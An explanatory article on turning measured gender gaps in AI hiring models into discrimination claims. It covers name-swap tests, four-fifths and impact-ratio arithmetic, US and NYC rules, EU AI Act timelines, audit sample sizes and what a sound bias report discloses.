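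The score is most useful for comparing versions of one model. If a developer runs the same prompts before and after a change in training, the wording, names and jobs stay the same, so a shift in the score must come from the model. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it described a lower score on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, as an improvement between two versions of Claude. But the change may affect only the kind of question in the test, as with the occupation programs whose bias returned after retraining. Running the real task a few times helps detect this. Also, once developers train a model on the test's sentences, or on close copies, a better score may only show that the model has learned those sentences. Keeping some wordings unpublished guards against this.

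If a simple test finds a clear gap across many names and wordings, that supports the claim that the model responds to gender under those conditions. If a later version has a smaller gap on the same prompts, the developer can say that this response has weakened. Someone choosing between models to screen engineers or write school stories needs a test of that task, using the instructions they plan to give the model.

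## From a measured gap to a claim about discrimination

Even a test of the right task, with the employer's own instructions, shows only a difference between scores. To claim that women lose interviews because of the model, a researcher has to know the cut-off that turns scores into decisions, who applies, and whether a recruiter can overrule the model. The researcher also needs evidence that an employer uses the model this way.

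### The cut-off

Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply for a job. Their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but the women's average is 0.1 standard deviations lower. The employer interviews everyone above a cut-off that lies $c$ standard deviations above the women's average. The pass rates are

$$\text{women: } 1 - \Phi(c), \qquad \text{men: } 1 - \Phi(c - 0.1),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

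| Women who pass | Men who pass | Difference in points | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.0% | 4.0 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 22.9% | 2.9 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 6.1% | 1.1 | 0.82 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.3 | 0.77 |

The model is the same in every row. As the employer gets stricter, the ratio falls but the difference in percentage points shrinks, so a critic can correctly quote a ratio of 0.77 while the software's seller correctly quotes a difference of 0.3 points. Publishing the two pass rates is better because readers can calculate either figure from them.

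American regulators have mostly used the ratio. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law on job discrimination. Under its 1978 guidelines on selection procedures, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The invented model's ratio is above 0.80 when 5 percent of the women pass, crosses it at about 3 percent, and is below it at 1 percent.

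Under the four-fifths guideline, a large difference may not count as adverse impact if it rests on a few people and isn't statistically significant. For example, with 1,000 applicants of each gender, the strictest cut-off in the table selects 10 women and 13 men, and one more woman would raise the ratio from 0.77 to 0.85. A difference that meets the guideline may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. Regulators also look first at the whole hiring process and usually don't pursue the separate steps if the final result shows no adverse impact, so they could miss a biased screening model if later interviews happened to offset its bias.

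In the Bocconi study, women's pass rate in the most male-dominated jobs was 4.8 points lower than men's. By the same arithmetic, this gap would break the guideline only if fewer than 24 percent of the men passed.

### What a low ratio means in American law

A low ratio is only the start of a legal argument. A disparate-impact claim challenges a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three steps of such a claim. First, the complainant must show that a particular practice causes the difference. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative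 with less impact.

The opinion mainly attacks the EEOC's guidelines, which it calls unconstitutional. It argues that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to balance their numbers. On this view, unequal effects matter only when they are strong evidence of intentional discrimination.

Federal agencies have since begun to drop the guidelines. The OPM, the government's personnel office, removed references to them from its hiring regulations in July 2026. The EEOC has sent its own withdrawal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency planned to complete the withdrawal in November and have it take effect in January 2027. Title VII, the federal statute that bans job discrimination, remains in force, so private plaintiffs and states can still bring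 disparate-impact claims.

This change may make name-swap experiments more useful as evidence. Title VII forbids treating someone differently "because of" sex, and an experiment in which a model's answer changes when only the name changes comes close to showing that kind of cause. A court would still have to decide whether the software's response to a name counts as the employer's treatment of a person.

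### Applicants and recruiters

In their hiring test, Gerszberg and colleagues told the models that spots were limited, but each model judged one candidate at a time and could have accepted them all. A real employer with ten interview slots has a cut-off that depends on the other applicants. If 100 people apply, about 10 percent get through, and if 1,000 apply, 1 percent do. With the same gap of 0.1 standard deviations, the larger applicant pool lowers the ratio of women's to men's pass rates from about 0.84 to about 0.77.

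A recruiter who reviews the model's decisions may or may not reduce the gap. If the model passes 5 percent of the women and 6.1 percent of the men, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.82. The ratio stays the same if the recruiter reads only the shortlist and keeps half of each group, but rises to about 0.94 if the recruiter accepts the whole shortlist plus a tenth of the rejected applicants in each group. Human review therefore helps most when the reviewer sees the applicants the model rejected, though it may not help at all if the reviewer trusts the model or favors the same applicants.

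About one in four organisations use automation or AI in hiring, according to the Society for Human Resource Management, which Gerszberg and colleagues cite. The concern is clearly real, but the figure covers many kinds of software. We can't tell from it how many employers let a chat model reject applicants, or what instructions they give it.

### Impact ratios in New York City

New York City has a law about these tools. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For a tool that selects people,

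$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a category}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected category}}.$$

In the department's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a category that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The rule does not set a minimum ratio.

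The scoring version of the impact ratio can hide a larger disparity at a strict cut-off. With the gap of 0.1 standard deviations, 48 percent of the women and 52 percent of the men score above the median, so the ratio is 0.92. If an employer interviews only the top 1 percent, the women's interview rate is 0.77 times the men's, but the scoring version still gives 0.92. The gap would have to reach 0.28 standard deviations for the scoring version to fall below four fifths.

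The distribution of scores can also make the impact ratio misleading. Suppose half the men score 90 and half 40, while half the women score 70 and half 60. The median is 65, and half of each group is above it, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But with a cut-off of 80, the employer would interview half the men and no women. The firm Holistic AI raised this problem of scores with two peaks, along with the problem of small samples, in a comment on the city's page for the rule, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

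The department's scoring example shows how small the samples can be. Women have an impact ratio of 0.82, but with 76 women and 92 men, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. One of the combined categories has only four people. Dividing by the highest category's rate increases the effect of chance, because the highest of many noisy rates is usually high by luck. If a tool treated everyone alike and an auditor compared 14 categories of 12 people each, a typical category would have an impact ratio of only about two thirds. Auditors may leave out a category with less than 2 percent of the data, but this removes only the smallest ones.

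### Real applicants and swapped names

A New York audit compares different people, whereas a name-swap experiment compares two versions of the same application, so either can show a gap that the other doesn't.

Suppose a model lowers every score under a woman's name by 0.1 standard deviations. If the women who apply are better qualified by the same amount, the two groups' scores are equal and the audit shows an impact ratio of 1.00, though a name swap would reveal the deduction. Now suppose a model ignores names but marks down career breaks, which are more common among the women in the pool. The name swap gives a gap of zero, but the impact ratio falls below 1. Whether this second model discriminates depends on whether career breaks matter for the job, which neither test measures.

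*Null Compliance* (2024) uses the term "disparate impact audit" instead of the city's "bias audit", because the calculation covers only disparate impact, and only by race and gender. The city's rule requires data from real use of the tool. An employer may rely on test data only when there isn't enough real-use data for a statistically significant audit, and must then explain how the test data was generated. A name-swap experiment could qualify only as test data under this exception.

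Few applicants have been able to read these audits. *Null Compliance* reports that students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them. A missing report doesn't prove a violation, because the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other criterion, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge for themselves whether their tool qualifies. An employer that gives the tool's score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion can decide that the law doesn't apply.

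In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the city department to become more aggressive, but that forecast is about the department's work in general, not this law in particular.

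The city's page shows no amendment to the rule since it took effect on 5 July 2023, but a federal change may force one. The rule takes its categories of race and sex from a report that employers file with the federal government. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish that report, and *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) describes the commission's 2–1 vote in December to end the data collection. Read literally, the city's definition would then refer to categories that no employer has to report.

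### Hiring systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how companies build and use hiring software but does not prescribe a ratio. It classes systems that recruit or select people, including by filtering applications or evaluating candidates, as high-risk. The developer must manage the system's risks, check its training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps against those biases. The developer must also document the system and design it so that a person can oversee it and override its output. An employer using the system must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs, and tell workers and applicants that it is in use.

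These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for hiring systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the duties of both developers and employers. Existing EU law against sex discrimination in hiring still applies, whatever software an employer uses.

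The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That should make audits of real applicants easier, since an auditor can't compare groups without knowing each applicant's group.

### One occupation at a time

Carlos Carrasco Farré, in his comments for SMC España, argues that audits of hiring systems in Europe should examine each occupation separately, because an audit based on averages would approve a system whose gaps cancel out across occupations, as they nearly did in the Bocconi study. New York's rule doesn't prevent this, since it lets auditors pool data from several employers and doesn't require separate results for each job.

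Pooling occupations can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose an employer interviews 40 percent of applicants for engineering jobs and 10 percent for office jobs, of women and men alike. If 800 men and 200 women apply for engineering, and 200 men and 800 women for office work, the employer interviews 340 of the 1,000 men and 160 of the 1,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.47 for the pooled applicants, although it is 1.00 within each occupation.

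The cost of splitting the data is sample size. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, an audit needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

applicants of each gender. To tell 5 percent from 6.1 percent takes about 6,600 women and 6,600 men in that one occupation. To tell 1 percent from 1.3 percent takes about 20,000 of each, and corrections for many comparisons raise both numbers.

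Few employers have that many applicants. NYU Langone Health, a large hospital group, told the city it received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in one year. Even if half the applications came from women and all were spread evenly over just 30 occupations, each occupation would have about 6,100 applications from each gender, slightly too few for the easier of the two comparisons.

Comparing average scores takes fewer applicants than comparing pass rates, since about 1,600 of each gender are enough to detect a gap of 0.1 standard deviations. But the auditor then has to assume how the scores are distributed to estimate how many people lose an interview. Name-swap experiments avoid the shortage of applicants, because a researcher can put as many names on as many résumés as the budget allows. It would be sensible to run name swaps for every occupation and audit real applicants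 in a few groups of similar jobs, comparing pass rates within each job before averaging them.

### What a sound report discloses

A reader should be able to find the following in any report of a name-based test:

- All the names, with their source and the share of women among the people who bear them, so that someone else can repeat the test with different ones.
- The exact prompts. When Gerszberg and colleagues asked models to give reasons, the chance of a "yes" fell by 15 to 40 percent, depending on the rest of the prompt. A change like that moves the cut-off, and the gap may move with it.
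- The model's exact version, its settings and the date of the test. Gerszberg and colleagues published their prompts but named models only as "GPT-4" or "Gemini", labels that cover several versions.
- The reference point, with the reason for choosing it.
- The unit of analysis, meaning whether the margin of error treats names, résumés or single answers as independent, and the gap in its own units. Gerszberg and colleagues built their bias score from one minus a p-value, which rises with the amount of data. A gap equal to its standard error scores 0.68, and the same gap measured with four times as much data scores 0.95.
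- Results for each occupation, with the number of decisions behind them and the pass rates for women and men.
- The limits of the claim. "This version of the model, with these instructions, approved these 120 résumés less often under 25 common American women's names than under 25 men's names" is a claim that a name swap can support. "Employers who use this model discriminate against women" also requires evidence about those employers' cut-offs, applicants and recruiters.
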